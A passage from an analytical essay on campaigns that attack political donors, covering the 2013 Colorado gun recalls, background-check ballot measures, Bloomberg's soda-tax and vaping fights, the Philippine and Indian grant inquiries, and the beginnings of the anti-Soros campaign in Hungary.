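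The senators' side had far more money. Its committees reported receiving about $3.5 million, though this probably counts some money twice because one committee passed its funds to others. Colorado Politics' *Morse goes down with political hit* (2013) put the figures at $2.6 million or more for the senators and about $523,000 for the recalls. Neither count includes groups that did not report to the state, such as the Kochs' Americans for Prosperity, which supported the recalls, and Americans for Responsible Solutions, the gun-control group founded by former congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords, which opposed them.

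Voters removed both senators on 10 September. The table uses the state's official results and the registration figures reported by the blog Colorado Pols.

| | Morse, Colorado Springs | Giron, Pueblo |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the recall | 9,131 | 19,451 |
| Votes against | 8,812 | 15,376 |
| Turnout of registered voters | 21% | 36% |
| Voters who would have had to switch to save the senator | 160 | 2,038 |

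### Why they lost

The senators' allies blamed the voting rules. Democrats had just passed a law to send every voter a mail ballot. The Libertarian Party sued for more time to nominate replacement candidates, and a judge ruled that the state constitution let candidates file until 15 days before the election. State law required ballots to be sent out at least 18 days before, so an all-mail election became impossible. Polling centres in Colorado Springs also opened nearly a week later than those in Pueblo.

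This explains Morse's defeat well but Giron's poorly. Morse lost by 319 votes, and about 11,000 fewer people voted than in his 2010 election, according to Media Matters' *What The Colorado Recall Doesn't Prove*. He thought another 500 voters would have saved him. In Giron's district, Democrats had cast nearly 3,000 more ballots than Republicans by the Sunday before the vote, according to KRDO's *Democrats outvoting Republicans in early results for Pueblo recall election*, which means that many Democrats must have voted against her.

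The laws were less popular as a package than individually. A Quinnipiac University poll, *Colorado Voters Oppose Recall Effort by Wide Margin* (2013), found that Coloradans opposed "the stricter new gun control laws" by 54% to 40%, but supported background checks for all buyers by 82% to 16% and split almost evenly on the magazine limit. In Giron's district, Public Policy Polling found that voters favoured wider checks by 68% to 27%, yet 54% supported removing her. Obama had won the district by almost 20 points, so the firm's Tom Jensen did not believe the recall result and held the poll back until after the election, according to TPM's *PPP Held Poll Showing Colo. Lawmaker Would Be Recalled* (2013). Because the voters also liked the NRA by 53% to 33%, he concluded that the NRA had turned the vote into a question about gun rights in general.

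Some voters opposed Giron for reasons other than guns. Gun-control groups paid for two focus groups of Pueblo Democrats, who said that she "went Denver" and took orders from party bosses, according to a local television report cited by Colorado Pols (2013). The gun-control groups had an interest in hearing that guns were not the problem, but one of Giron's canvassers also told The Colorado Independent (*Last Dance for Angela Giron*, 2013) that voters disliked her support for civil unions and for lower tuition for undocumented students.

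The NRA blamed Morse's defeat on Bloomberg, calling him "political poison". Dudley Brown, president of Rocky Mountain Gun Owners, told NPR that anyone who took Bloomberg's money took on his whole agenda, including "banning Big Gulps", according to WWNO's *6 Lessons From The Colorado Gun Wars* (2013). Hostility to Bloomberg could plausibly have motivated people to vote in a September election when only a fifth of Morse's district voted. But none of these polls asked voters about Bloomberg. Giron's critics complained that she answered to outsiders, meaning politicians in Denver.

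Morse's margin was so small that almost any of these explanations could account for the result. If naming Bloomberg changed the votes of 160 people, or brought 319 extra gun owners to the polls, it decided the election. In Pueblo, naming him would have had to change about one vote in 17, which is a large effect for a donor who supplied around a tenth of the money.

### Hickenlooper, Hudak and the 2014 election

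The outsider charge had a clearer effect on the senators' allies. TPM's *Colorado Guv* reported that in October 2013 Hickenlooper, who had signed the laws, said it was "probably not a bad idea" for outside organisations, including Bloomberg's, to stay out of the state's affairs. By then gun-rights activists were trying to recall a third senator, Evie Hudak. She resigned in November, before the recall reached the ballot, so that Democrats could appoint her successor and keep their one-seat majority. The successor, Rachel Zenzinger, lost the seat in 2014, and Republicans took the Senate by 18 to 17, according to Recall Elections Blog's *Colorado* (2014).

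Democrats won back the other two seats in that election by about 10 points each. Their candidate in Pueblo, Leroy Garcia, had opposed the gun bills as a state representative. Their candidate in Colorado Springs, Michael Merrifield, had worked for Bloomberg's gun group. Merrifield beat the founder of a local gun club in the same autumn that the NRA ran its Bloomberg advertisements in Colorado, and said afterwards that voters cared far more about education and jobs, according to the Associated Press' *Colorado Democrats Win Seats Lost Over Gun Bills Back* (2014). Bob Loevy, a political analyst, told KRDO (2014) that the seats had always been Democratic and returned to the party once the regular electorate voted.

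The laws stayed in force, and the attack also did not shift statewide opinion of them. Quinnipiac University (2013) found 54% opposed and 40% in favour in August, and 55% opposed and 40% in favour in November, after the recalls.

### Washington, Nevada and Maine

After Newtown, a dozen states tightened their gun laws and twice as many loosened them, according to GBH's *Bloomberg Seeks to Alter Gun Debate With $50 Million and Moms* (2014). Everytown decided to bypass reluctant legislatures with ballot measures. It backed three very similar ones requiring background checks on most private gun sales and transfers: Washington's Initiative 594 in 2014, and Nevada's Question 1 and Maine's Question 3 in 2016.

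Washington's legislature refused to pass such a law in 2013 and 2014. Voters then easily approved the initiative, by 1,242,734 votes to 853,990 (Washington Secretary of State, *November 4, 2014 General Election Results*, 2014). Nevada's measure passed by fewer than 10,000 votes out of 1.1 million, and Maine's failed by about 27,000 out of 761,000.

The table's presidential column gives Hillary Clinton's share of the votes cast for her or Donald Trump. The gun column gives the estimated share of adults living in a home with a gun, from the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

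| Measure | Yes vote | Clinton's share, 2016 | Adults in a home with a gun | Supporters' money | Opponents' money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2014 | 59.3% | 58.8% | About 42% | Over $10 million | Over $1 million for a rival measure |
| Nevada, 2016 | 50.4% | 51.3% | About 47% | Well over $10 million | About $6 million |
| Maine, 2016 | 48.2% | 51.6% | About 47% | Over $5 million | Under $2 million |

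Party explains most of the pattern. In Washington and Nevada, the measure's share of the vote came within a point of Clinton's. In Maine it fell more than three points short, and the shortfall looks bigger against Obama's 2012 result, about 58% of the two-party vote in both Maine and Washington. Gun ownership was about the same in Nevada and Maine, so it can't explain why their results differed. It may partly explain why both trailed Washington.

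The outsider charge may be one reason for the rest of Maine's shortfall. Everytown supplied most of the supporters' money in Maine and Nevada, and the NRA campaigned against both measures as Bloomberg's. In Washington the donors were harder to portray as outsiders. Everytown spent more than $4 million there, according to The Washington Times (2014), but Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer, the former head of Microsoft, also gave, and both lived in the state. Earlier in the campaign, when it had raised about $3.2 million, 84 percent of the money had come from the Seattle area, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Restricting gun background checks*.

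Nevada is hard to explain this way. It had the most outside money and by far the best-funded opposition, yet its measure fell less than a point short of Clinton's share. Perhaps the outsider charge persuades fewer people there, because only about a quarter of Nevadans were born in the state, compared with nearly two-thirds of people in Maine. Maine is also one of the most rural states, with a strong hunting tradition, and many hunters worried that the law would make it a crime to lend a friend a rifle. Nearly all Nevadans live in cities, and the measure won only in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. Most county sheriffs opposed the measure in both states.

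Three elections are too few to separate that many causes. If the outsider charge explained all of the Maine measure's shortfall against Clinton's vote, it decided the result, because a switch by fewer than 2% of voters would have passed the measure. If it explained half, the vote would have been almost tied without it. In Nevada, a switch by one voter in 200 would have defeated the measure.

The outsider charge can't explain why all three measures did so much worse than the polls. Surveys regularly find that more than 80% of Americans favour universal background checks, but even in Washington, where the billionaires were local, only 59% voted for them. People who like an idea in a survey seem to return to their party's position when they face a specific law and a campaign against it.

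After Nevada voters approved new background checks, the FBI declined to run them, and in December 2016 the state's Republican attorney general, Adam Laxalt, who had campaigned against the measure, declared the law unenforceable. A Democratic legislature and governor replaced it in 2019. In Maine, legislators extended background checks to advertised sales in 2024, after a gunman killed 18 people in Lewiston. In 2025 Maine voters approved a "red flag" law with more than 60% of the vote. The law lets families ask a court to remove guns from a dangerous relative.

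### Virginia and the states after 2019

Everytown then put more of its money into electing legislators. In 2018, gun-control groups outspent the NRA in congressional elections for the first time. The biggest state-level test was Virginia, where the NRA has its headquarters. In May 2019, a gunman killed 12 people in a municipal building in Virginia Beach. Governor Ralph Northam called a special session on guns, and the Republican majority adjourned it after about 90 minutes. Everytown spent around $2.5 million on that November's elections, several times what the NRA spent, and Democrats won both chambers.

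Again, Bloomberg's effect is hard to isolate. Voters told pollsters that guns were among their most important issues, which suggests the money at least did not hurt. But a court had redrawn some House districts in Democrats' favor, and President Trump was unpopular in the contested suburbs.

In 2020 the new majority passed background checks for all gun sales, a red flag law and a limit of one handgun purchase a month. A ban on selling assault weapons failed when four Democratic senators voted with the Republicans in committee. Meanwhile most of Virginia's counties declared themselves "Second Amendment sanctuaries", and about 22,000 people, many of them armed, rallied in Richmond that January. That looks like hardening, though the bills they were protesting were about to become law and would have drawn a crowd whoever had paid for the election. Republicans won back the governorship and the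 House of Delegates in 2021, but the 2020 laws survived. Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat who had once volunteered for Moms Demand Action, won the governorship in 2025.

Colorado moved the same way, passing a red flag law in 2019 and restricting sales of many semi-automatic weapons in 2025. Giffords' *New Polling Shows Need for Colorado Candidates to Focus on Gun Safety* (2023) reported that voters there wanted stronger gun laws by 62% to 29%. Giffords, the gun-control group that the former congresswoman leads, asked a different question from Quinnipiac's in 2013, so the figures do not measure the change exactly.

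Everytown pledged $60 million for the 2020 elections and $45 million for 2024. Meanwhile, New York's attorney general sued the NRA in 2020 over its executives' spending, and in 2024 a jury found that its long-time leader, Wayne LaPierre, had misused its money. Even so, Republican states kept loosening their gun laws. By 2024, 29 states let most adults carry a concealed handgun without a permit, while about 20 required background checks on at least some private sales.

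### Did the attack widen the party gap?

Pew Research Center has long asked Americans whether it is more important to protect the right to own guns or to control gun ownership. In the early 2000s, Republicans were roughly 20 points more likely than Democrats to choose gun rights. The gap was more than 50 points by 2017 and about 60 in 2024. Gallup asks whether laws on gun sales should be stricter. In 2020, 85% of Democrats said yes, while Republican support fell to 22% from 36% a year earlier.

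The timing does not fit the idea that attacks on Bloomberg caused this. One of the sharpest moves towards gun rights in Pew's series came between 2008 and 2009, after Obama's election and five years before the NRA's national campaign against Bloomberg. Gallup measured the 14-point drop among Republicans in autumn 2020, in a year of riots, a pandemic and record gun sales. Bloomberg had also run for president, but he left the race in March.

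Colorado opinion on the new gun laws was already sharply split by party. In August 2013, a year before the ad "Insult" first aired, 78% of the state's Democrats and 7% of its Republicans supported them, so an attack on a donor could not have lowered Republican support by much.

Guns had become a party issue for reasons that had little to do with Bloomberg. Rural conservatives had been leaving the Democratic Party for decades, the NRA had come to endorse few Democrats, and mass shootings set off party-line fights in Congress. The attack on Bloomberg may have widened the divide by tying gun laws to a rich New Yorker who had also tried to limit soda sizes. Only a comparison like the one researchers made for the "truth" campaign could show how much.

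Background checks divided the parties less. In the same Colorado poll, 70% of Republicans and 98% of Democrats supported them for all gun buyers. After seven years of attacks on Mayors Against Illegal Guns and its founder, most Republicans still supported its main proposal.

### Survivors and local chapters

Gun-control groups answered the outsider charge mainly by having people other than Bloomberg represent their campaigns. The official sponsor of Washington's initiative was Cheryl Stumbo, who survived a shooting at the Jewish Federation in Seattle in 2006. The coalition behind the initiative included doctors, clergy, businesses and unions, and the state's League of Women Voters gathered signatures and raised money. In Colorado Springs, Lonnie and Sandy Phillips, whose daughter Jessica Ghawi was killed in the Aurora cinema shooting, went door to door for Morse.

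Some parents of shooting victims ran for office. Lucy McBath, whose 17-year-old son Jordan Davis was shot dead in Florida in 2012, worked for Moms Demand Action and won a suburban Atlanta seat in Congress in 2018 with millions of dollars of support from Everytown. Tom Sullivan, whose son Alex died in Aurora, won a seat in Colorado's House the same year and sponsored the red flag law. Gun-rights activists and a state Republican official started a recall drive against him in 2019 and gave up within weeks.

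These elections can't show how much a local messenger helps against the outsider charge, because none of them varied the messenger while keeping the rest the same. Sullivan's story may have helped him survive where Morse lost, since it would be hard to persuade a district that a local father was a New York billionaire's puppet. But Colorado had become much more Democratic by 2019, and Morse lost even though the Phillipses canvassed for him and he was himself a former paramedic and police chief. Of the three ballot campaigns, Washington's had the most local faces and the biggest win, but Washington was also the most Democratic of the three states and its campaign had the most local money.

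When survivors spoke, the NRA usually left them alone and kept attacking Bloomberg. During his presidential campaign, he ran a Super Bowl advertisement in which a mother talked about her murdered son. TheBlaze's *NRA fires back at Michael Bloomberg's misleading gun control ad* reported that the NRA accused him of leaving out facts and of wanting to disarm ordinary people while he enjoyed armed security. The NRA also responded with women who said they needed guns to defend themselves, as it had with Kimberly Weeks in 2014. Its use of these women suggests it did not think attacking Bloomberg as a billionaire was enough to answer a grieving mother.

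The money also kept the volunteers going. In 2014 sceptics compared Moms Demand Action with the Million Mom March, which brought hundreds of thousands of people to Washington in 2000 and then largely fizzled. Robert Spitzer, a political scientist who studies gun policy, told NPR that the new effort looked much like earlier ones that had faltered. Moms Demand Action has since lasted more than a decade. Bloomberg Philanthropies, the donor's own foundation, now counts nearly 10 million Everytown supporters, though its count doesn't show how many are active. The volunteers of 2000 had no comparable donor to pay for offices, lawyers and trainers between shootings.

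## Bloomberg on soda and vaping, 2012 to 2026

The NRA's 2014 advertisement listed snack foods and soda ahead of guns because Michael Bloomberg already had a reputation for policing what people ate and drank. Drinks companies and vape sellers attacked him in similar ways. In American cities, these attacks seem to have hurt soda taxes less than the cost to shoppers did. They were more effective overseas, because Philippine lawmakers and Indian officials could treat his grants as foreign interference without showing that he profited from them. Philip Morris International, which did stand to profit, openly funded its own foundation, and most health bodies refused to work with it.

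### The drinks limit and the "Nanny" advertisement

In May 2012 Bloomberg proposed to stop New York's restaurants, cinemas and food carts from selling sugary drinks in containers larger than 16 ounces, about half a litre. Days later the Center for Consumer Freedom ran a full-page advertisement in the New York Times that showed him in a matronly dress and said New Yorkers needed "a mayor, not a nanny". The group also called him the "Great Dictator" on its website (Forer and Katrandjian 2012, *Soft Drink Industry Fights Back, Depicting Bloomberg as Nanny*).

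This was hardly a donor attack, because Bloomberg was the elected mayor and everyone knew the proposal was his. The advertisement criticized both the rule and the kind of man who would want it. *Who's Your Nanny?*, an article on paternalism and public health, describes how quickly the debate then turned to government overreach.

The advertiser, the Center for Consumer Freedom, hid the sources of its money. The Washington lobbyist Rick Berman started it as the Guest Choice Network to fight restrictions on smoking in restaurants. Philip Morris pledged $600,000 in 1995, most of the seed money, according to a Washington Post report quoted in U.S. Right to Know's *Center for Consumer Freedom*. A whistleblower later leaked a list of donors. PR Watch's *"Consumer Freedom's" Corporate Funding Exposed* reported that Coca-Cola, Wendy's and Tyson Foods had given $200,000 each.

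That list was about ten years old by 2012, so it does not show who paid for the "Nanny" advertisement. Marion Nestle, a nutrition professor and critic of the soda companies, had written that "it doesn't take much to guess" who paid for an earlier one (Nestle (2009), in *The soft drink industry strikes back*). Her guess is probably right, but it rests on past donors and a shared interest.

The drinks companies also paid for a coalition, New Yorkers for Beverage Choices, whose name sounds like that of a residents' group. In its radio advertisement, actors with New York accents asked whether the mayor should choose their drinks. The trade publication CSP Daily News identified the sponsor as the American Beverage Association, the soft-drink makers' lobby. When the New York branch of the civil-rights organisation NAACP and the Hispanic Federation supported the industry's lawsuit against the limit,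 health campaigners pointed out that Coca-Cola had given money to both. Berman's organisation made similar charges against its critics, and had run a website since 2001 describing who funded them.

None of this decided the outcome, because a judge struck down the limit in March 2013, the day before it was due to take effect, and the state's highest court agreed in 2014 that the city's health board had exceeded its powers. But the episode is a useful baseline because New Yorkers had elected Bloomberg three times and could not object to him as an outsider. In a New York Times poll in August 2012, 60% of them called the limit a bad idea, so they must have had other reasons for disliking it.

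### Three soda taxes

After he left office, Bloomberg paid for campaigns to tax sugary drinks in other cities, where critics could fairly call him an outsider. The spending figures in this table are approximate.

| Place | Decision | Opponents' money | Supporters' money | Bloomberg's part in the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, California, 2014 | Voters passed a tax of 1 cent an ounce with 76% | $2.4 million | Under $1 million, most of it from Bloomberg | Small; supporters campaigned against "Big Soda" |
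| Philadelphia, 2016 | The council passed a tax of 1.5 cents an ounce by 13 to 4 | Over $10 million | About $2 million, part of it from Bloomberg | Small; the mayor talked about pre-schools |
| Cook County, Illinois, 2017 | The county board repealed a tax of 1 cent an ounce by 15 to 2 | Several million dollars | At least $5 million, nearly all from Bloomberg | Large; his advertisements were the main public defence of the tax |

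Bloomberg advertised heavily in Cook County, which includes Chicago, because the tax there was already in trouble. It was the only tax in the table that failed, despite his money, and the one he defended most conspicuously. The table alone therefore makes his visibility look more harmful than it may have been.

The Cook County board approved the soda tax in November 2016 only when its president, Toni Preckwinkle, broke a tie. Shops began to collect it in August 2017 and listed it separately on receipts. It covered diet drinks, which weakened the claim that it was about health, and shoppers could avoid it by driving to the next county. Federal officials also objected to how the county handled customers who paid with food stamps. In a poll for a business group that August, more than four in five voters disapproved of the tax. Most of Bloomberg's advertising came afterwards, so it can't have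 created the hostility, but it may have made the repeal easier for commissioners to defend.

Philadelphia's previous mayor twice failed to get a soda tax through the council by presenting it mainly as a health measure. His successor, Jim Kenney, promised to spend the money on pre-schools, parks and libraries. Bernie Sanders, then running for president, opposed the tax because it would fall hardest on the poor, an objection that does not depend on who funds the campaign. Kenney won re-election in 2019.

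The industry's choice of message is probably the best evidence of what it thought would move votes. In San Francisco and Oakland in 2016, it told voters that the measures were a "grocery tax" and said much less about Bloomberg, though he was spending millions there. Both measures passed with more than 60%. A similar tax got about 56% in San Francisco in 2014, when Bloomberg was not a major donor. The 2016 tax was half the size, which may explain the gain, but his money plainly did not defeat it. The best evidence that his involvement hurt comes from Santa Fe, where voters rejected a soda tax for pre-schools by 57% to 43% in May 2017, after Bloomberg and the industry had each spent around a million dollars. But a new tax of two cents an ounce could have lost without him.

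These results look like swamping, since anyone who buys soda can work out what the tax will cost without knowing who the donor is.

The soda companies did better at the state level. In 2018 California's legislature banned new local soda taxes until 2031, after the industry threatened a ballot measure that would have made it harder for cities to raise any tax. Arizona and Michigan passed similar bans, and Washington's voters approved one that the industry advertised as a way to protect groceries from taxes. Few places adopted a soda tax after that, though Santa Cruz defied the California ban and narrowly passed one in 2024. Berkeley voted in the same election to make its tax permanent.

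### Flavoured vapes at the ballot box

In September 2019 Bloomberg pledged $160 million for a campaign against teenage vaping and flavoured e-cigarettes. Vaping advocates often accuse him of buying prohibition. Voters have had several chances to reject the policies he backs, usually with a nicotine company funding the opposition.

Juul, then the largest American e-cigarette maker, put about $19 million into a 2019 measure to overturn San Francisco's suspension of e-cigarette sales, and Bloomberg helped to fund the opposition. Juul dropped its campaign before the vote, and the measure lost by 82% to 18%. In 2022 tobacco companies forced a referendum on California's ban on most flavoured tobacco. Bloomberg was the main donor to the campaign defending the ban, and 63% of voters chose to keep it. He also gave money to defend Denver's flavour ban, which voters kept by more than two to one in 2025,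 even though the outsider charge had earlier helped to unseat two senators in Colorado.

All three electorates lean Democratic, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen in Nevada or Maine. But they suggest that attacking a rich outsider is difficult when the attacker sells the product in question.

### The Philippine inquiry

Since 2007 Bloomberg has paid for tobacco control in low- and middle-income countries through partners including the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and the International Union Against Tuberculosis and Lung Disease (The Union), which recommends that such countries ban e-cigarettes.

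On 8 October 2020 the Philippine Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held an online consultation on rules for vapes and heated tobacco. Estrellita Suansing, a member of the House of Representatives, asked whether the FDA had taken money from any international organisation. Its officers first denied this, then admitted receiving a grant from The Union, according to *House suspends public consultations on vape, heated tobacco*. Suansing and Deogracias Savellano, who represents a tobacco-growing province, called for an inquiry into whether the FDA had taken the money in exchange for "specific and predefined policies".

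The committee held two hearings in 2021, and its report (Philippine House of Representatives, 2021) gives the terms of the grant. The Union provided $150,430 between 2017 and 2020, and the government expected to add $335,864, so outside money was just under a third of the planned total. Most of the grant paid temporary staff, who reviewed research and foreign rules before the FDA drafted its own. The FDA returned what it had not spent. Ariel Ronquillo, a civil service official, told the committee that the FDA had broken no law because its statute let it accept grants, and that a violation would require the donor to interfere directly in policy.

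Nobody showed that The Union had done so. The rules themselves are some evidence against it, because The Union and several local anti-smoking groups wanted a ban and the FDA chose regulation. Some members said that new rules tended to follow new grants. Ana Rivera, the FDA official who oversaw the project, answered that the agency had written a similar order in 2014 without outside funding. The critics had a better point about the staff, because people paid by an anti-vaping organisation may read the evidence with its views in mind. They also had a good complaint about disclosure, since the FDA admitted to the grant only under questioning.

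The accusations went well beyond this. Representative Rufus Rodriguez said the officials had become "agents of foreign principals", according to Manila Bulletin's *Solons flag possible violations on FDA's receipt of money from foreign NGO* (2021). The committee never asked the justice department whether the donors had registered as foreign agents, but it concluded that they might be liable for not registering. Representative Rodante Marcoleta wanted to be sure that Bloomberg had no business competing with e-cigarettes. He admitted this would be hard to establish, and the committee found no such business.

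Vaping groups made the sovereignty argument outside Congress. In Manila Bulletin's *FDA urged to stop accepting foreign money influencing local policy* (2021), one advocate asked for a law against grants to regulators from foreign organisations "with vested interests". Some of these groups had foreign ties too. Ulysses Dorotheo, who runs a regional anti-smoking alliance, pointed out that the Coalition of Asia Pacific Tobacco Harm Reduction Advocates belonged to an international network with a grant from a foundation that Philip Morris International funded (Villaruel 2021, in *Philippines*). The committee had invited a representative of the coalition to its hearings on foreign money.

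Villaruel also traced pandemic aid paid for by Philip Morris to areas or organisations linked to five of the FDA's critics in Congress. A programme supported by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids had paid for the article. Both sides were inferring control from a chain of grants, but protective equipment for a city's hospitals is weak evidence that its congressman could be bought.

The committee called the FDA's grant "questionable" but argued that agencies should be free to accept donations from the tobacco industry, with some limits on communication. It had heard that officials held back 373 respirators given by a tobacco magnate's companies during the pandemic, which was a fair example of a rule applied too rigidly. Manila Bulletin's *House calls for tighter measures against foreign interference in local policy making* (2021) reported that the committee asked for an audit of foreign grants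 and a ban on undisclosed ones.

The law that followed, the Congress of the Philippines' *Republic Act No. 11900* (2022), gave the trade department exclusive jurisdiction over the matters it covered, leaving the FDA mainly to advise on standards and approve health claims. It lowered the minimum age for buying vapes from 21 to 18 and did not mention foreign grants to regulators. Dorotheo called the inquiry a smokescreen, meant to make the FDA look unfit to regulate. The timing gives his claim some support, but also suggests that the bill didn't depend on the scandal. House committees had approved an earlier vape bill in August 2020, two months before the grant came to light, and the House passed the final one before the second hearing.

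By 2026 the health department was asking for a total ban on vapes. Its staff had bought them online with a fake account just by declaring an age, according to Tempo's *Senators back total ban on vape products amid youth addiction fears* (2026). The 2022 law lets buyers declare their own age to enter a seller's website but requires proof on delivery. In August the trade department, which was still in charge of vapes, said that 292 of the 313 brands it had found on the market were unregistered, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Philippines Says 93% of Vape Brands Unregistered* (2026). By then Rodriguez was proposing a vape tax of 15 pesos a millilitre, while health groups wanted at least 80.

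### India's licences

Indian officials could do more because an existing law, the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act (FCRA), requires groups to hold a licence from the home ministry before they receive money from abroad.

In 2016 the ministry's intelligence wing wrote a three-page note on Bloomberg's charity. Reuters' *Bloomberg charity scrutinized by India for anti-tobacco funding, lobbying* described a chart in the note showing money passing to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and then to five Indian groups, which the wing accused of lobbying. According to Tobacco Reporter's *Lives versus livelihoods* (2017), the wing conceded that the aim of freeing India from tobacco "cannot be faulted", but said the industry brought in $5 billion a year and supported millions of people. The government also had its own money at stake, because a state-owned insurer is among the largest shareholders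 in ITC, India's biggest cigarette maker.

The ministry declined to renew the licence of one of the five, the Institute of Public Health in Bengaluru, partly because of the note. The institute said it received no details of the case against it. In April 2017 the ministry cancelled the licence of the much larger Public Health Foundation of India (PHFI), which had support from the Gates Foundation. The ministry cited lobbying on tobacco, but it also alleged misuse of HIV/AIDS funds and undeclared bank accounts, so tobacco may not have been the main reason. PHFI denied lobbying, according to Governance Now's *PHFI denies lobbying with parliamentarians on tobacco control policy* (2017). Its experts had given evidence on cigarette warnings in 2015, but at a parliamentary committee's request, according to Scroll.in.

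Delhi's government then barred a Bloomberg-funded charity from tobacco-control work in December 2018, according to Reuters' *Delhi govt bars Bloomberg-funded charity body from tobacco control work*. SEEDS, an Indian charity caught up in the dispute, replied that it held a valid licence. But The Wire reported that SEEDS also told Delhi its contract with Bloomberg's partners might delay the release of some details of its funding, which was awkward for Bloomberg because openness was his best defence.

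The Indian case shows how an attack on a donor can defeat the grantees without reversing the policies they supported. The larger health warnings that the note blamed on Bloomberg's lobbying stayed on cigarette packs, and in 2019 India banned the sale of e-cigarettes, which is roughly what The Union recommends. The health ministry had wanted stronger tobacco control all along.

Meanwhile the licensing law grew stricter for everyone. In 2020 Parliament barred licensed groups from passing foreign money to other groups. On 22 June 2026 the home ministry adopted rules giving it new powers over the management and leadership of groups with foreign funding, according to Human Rights Watch's *India* (2026). The government has also used the law against environmental and human-rights groups, so Bloomberg's tobacco money can explain only a small part of the tightening.

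### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

In September 2017 Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year for 12 years to the new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which would fund research on ending smoking, including the use of less harmful products. The foundation's president was Derek Yach, who had helped develop the tobacco-control treaty while at the World Health Organization (WHO).

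The company disclosed its sponsorship, which it had hidden with the front groups of the 1990s, but health bodies still refused to work with the foundation. Within weeks the WHO said it would not work with it and urged governments to do the same. In January 2018 the deans of 17 public health schools in the United States and Canada said they would take none of its money. The Indian government, which was investigating Bloomberg's grants, also warned against the foundation. A health ministry official wrote that any collaboration "should be avoided", Kalra reported for Reuters.

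The foundation's defenders argued that it had an independent board, that its bylaws kept the company out of its decisions, and that more than a billion smokers needed help whoever paid for the research. People without tobacco funding also supported their view of e-cigarettes. Cochrane's reviews have found that nicotine e-cigarettes help more people quit than patches or gum do. Rejecting that finding because it suits Philip Morris would be an *ad hominem* fallacy.

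Critics doubted that the foundation could be trusted. Philip Morris International sells iQOS, a device that heats tobacco, so it gains when smokers switch products instead of quitting. It also still sold hundreds of billions of cigarettes a year. Tess Legg and colleagues at the University of Bath examined the foundation's tax return for 2018 and found that it had spent more on communications than on research grants. Bloomberg's charity funds that research group, but anyone can read the return. The return covered the foundation's first full year, when it had not yet awarded many grants and might be expected to spend heavily on publicity.

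The company cut its pledge in 2020. In 2023 it made a last payment of $122.5 million and ended the agreement early. In 2024 the foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking and said it would no longer take money from the industry. It was still funded by what Philip Morris had already given, and many health bodies avoided it.

### Profit and nationality

Bloomberg and Philip Morris International both disclosed their main gifts and worked through organisations that claimed to make their own decisions. Scientists deciding whose research to trust shunned the company's foundation but kept working with Bloomberg's, as one would expect if they cared mostly about whether the funder stood to profit.

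The treaty on tobacco control contains the same distinction. Under it, governments are supposed to protect their policies from the industry's commercial interests and to mobilise public and private money for tobacco control, especially in poorer countries. The Philippine FDA could therefore say that it had followed the treaty when it took The Union's grant and refused the industry's.

Home ministries and congressional committees were asking who should have a say in their countries' laws, so a donor's nationality mattered to them whether or not he profited. The United States bars foreigners from giving to its election campaigns for a similar reason, and many Americans would object if a foreign billionaire paid for staff who helped draft their drug regulator's rules.

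Unlike Bloomberg's opponents in Colorado and Cook County, governments did not have to persuade voters, which makes the charge of foreign influence easy to use selectively. The Indian note raised concerns about both tobacco revenue and foreign influence. Philippine lawmakers who called a $150,430 health grant an attack on sovereignty were willing to accept gifts from cigarette companies. Hungary's government had passed a law on foreign-funded groups in 2017 with George Soros in mind.

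## George Soros, 2004 to 2026: from campaign slogan to state action

Hungary's law on foreign-funded groups was part of a long campaign against George Soros that American Republicans had begun in 2004. Viktor Orbán's government took it much further, with billboards, a mass mailing and laws that drove a university out of the country. By 2025 the campaign had returned to the United States as an instruction to federal prosecutors. Its effect on votes in either country is hard to tell because so much else was going on at each election. The harm governments did to organisations Soros funded is easier to trace.

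### The 2004 election and after

Soros spent the 1980s and 1990s funding dissidents, schools and universities in communist and formerly communist countries. He became a major donor in American elections only in 2003, when he told the Washington Post that removing George W. Bush was now the central focus of his life. He gave about $27 million to independent groups that canvassed voters or advertised against Bush, more than any other individual gave to such groups in the 2004 election.

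A spokeswoman for the Republican National Committee replied that Soros had "purchased the Democratic Party". In August 2004 Dennis Hastert, the Speaker of the House, said on Fox News that he didn't know where Soros got his money and wondered whether some of it came from "drug groups". Soros demanded an apology. Hastert's office said he had meant campaigns to relax the drug laws. Soros did fund such campaigns, but the money went from him to them.

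The attack could expose little, since Soros had announced his gifts and toured the country speaking against Bush. Bush won by about two and a half points, and nobody has shown that the attack gained him votes. In 2010 Glenn Beck, then a Fox News host, called Soros "The Puppet Master" in a series of programmes, with marionettes hanging in the studio. By then conservative talk shows regularly discussed Soros, though the Republican pollster Ed Goeas later said the attacks had had little effect.

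### Two consultants in Budapest

Orbán's campaign against Soros came from two American consultants. Arthur Finkelstein had worked for Republican senators since the 1970s and helped Benjamin Netanyahu win Israel's election in 1996. His partner, George Birnbaum, had been Netanyahu's chief of staff. Netanyahu recommended them to Orbán, and they advised his party, Fidesz, before it won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010.

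Finkelstein believed that people vote against things more readily than for them. After 2010 Orbán had no strong domestic opponent. In a 2019 BuzzFeed News article by the journalist Hannes Grassegger, Birnbaum said they had wanted an enemy with a face, because people will fight a person more willingly than an idea. He called Soros the perfect enemy. Soros was born in Budapest, lived in New York, had made his fortune speculating on currencies and funded human-rights groups that criticised the government. He also wasn't on any ballot, so attacking him carried little risk. Orbán had studied at Oxford in 1989 on a Soros scholarship.

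Pro-government newspapers began writing about Soros's grantees in 2013, but the charge lacked a subject that ordinary voters cared about until the refugee crisis of 2015. That September Soros published an article proposing that the European Union admit at least a million asylum seekers a year, a figure he later cut to 300,000. The government called this the "Soros Plan" and claimed that EU officials were carrying it out on his behalf and that Hungarian opposition parties and charities worked for him. Soros had proposed the plan, but the government's other claims would have needed evidence that he controlled these people and groups.

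In July 2017 the Hungarian government covered the country in posters of a smiling Soros with the words "Let's not let Soros have the last laugh". Some people scrawled "stinking Jew" on them. András Heisler, who led the main federation of Hungarian Jewish communities, asked Orbán to take them down. Israel's ambassador also objected, but Israel's foreign ministry then issued a clarification saying that criticism of Soros was legitimate because he funded groups that defamed Israel. The posters came down shortly before Netanyahu visited Budapest.

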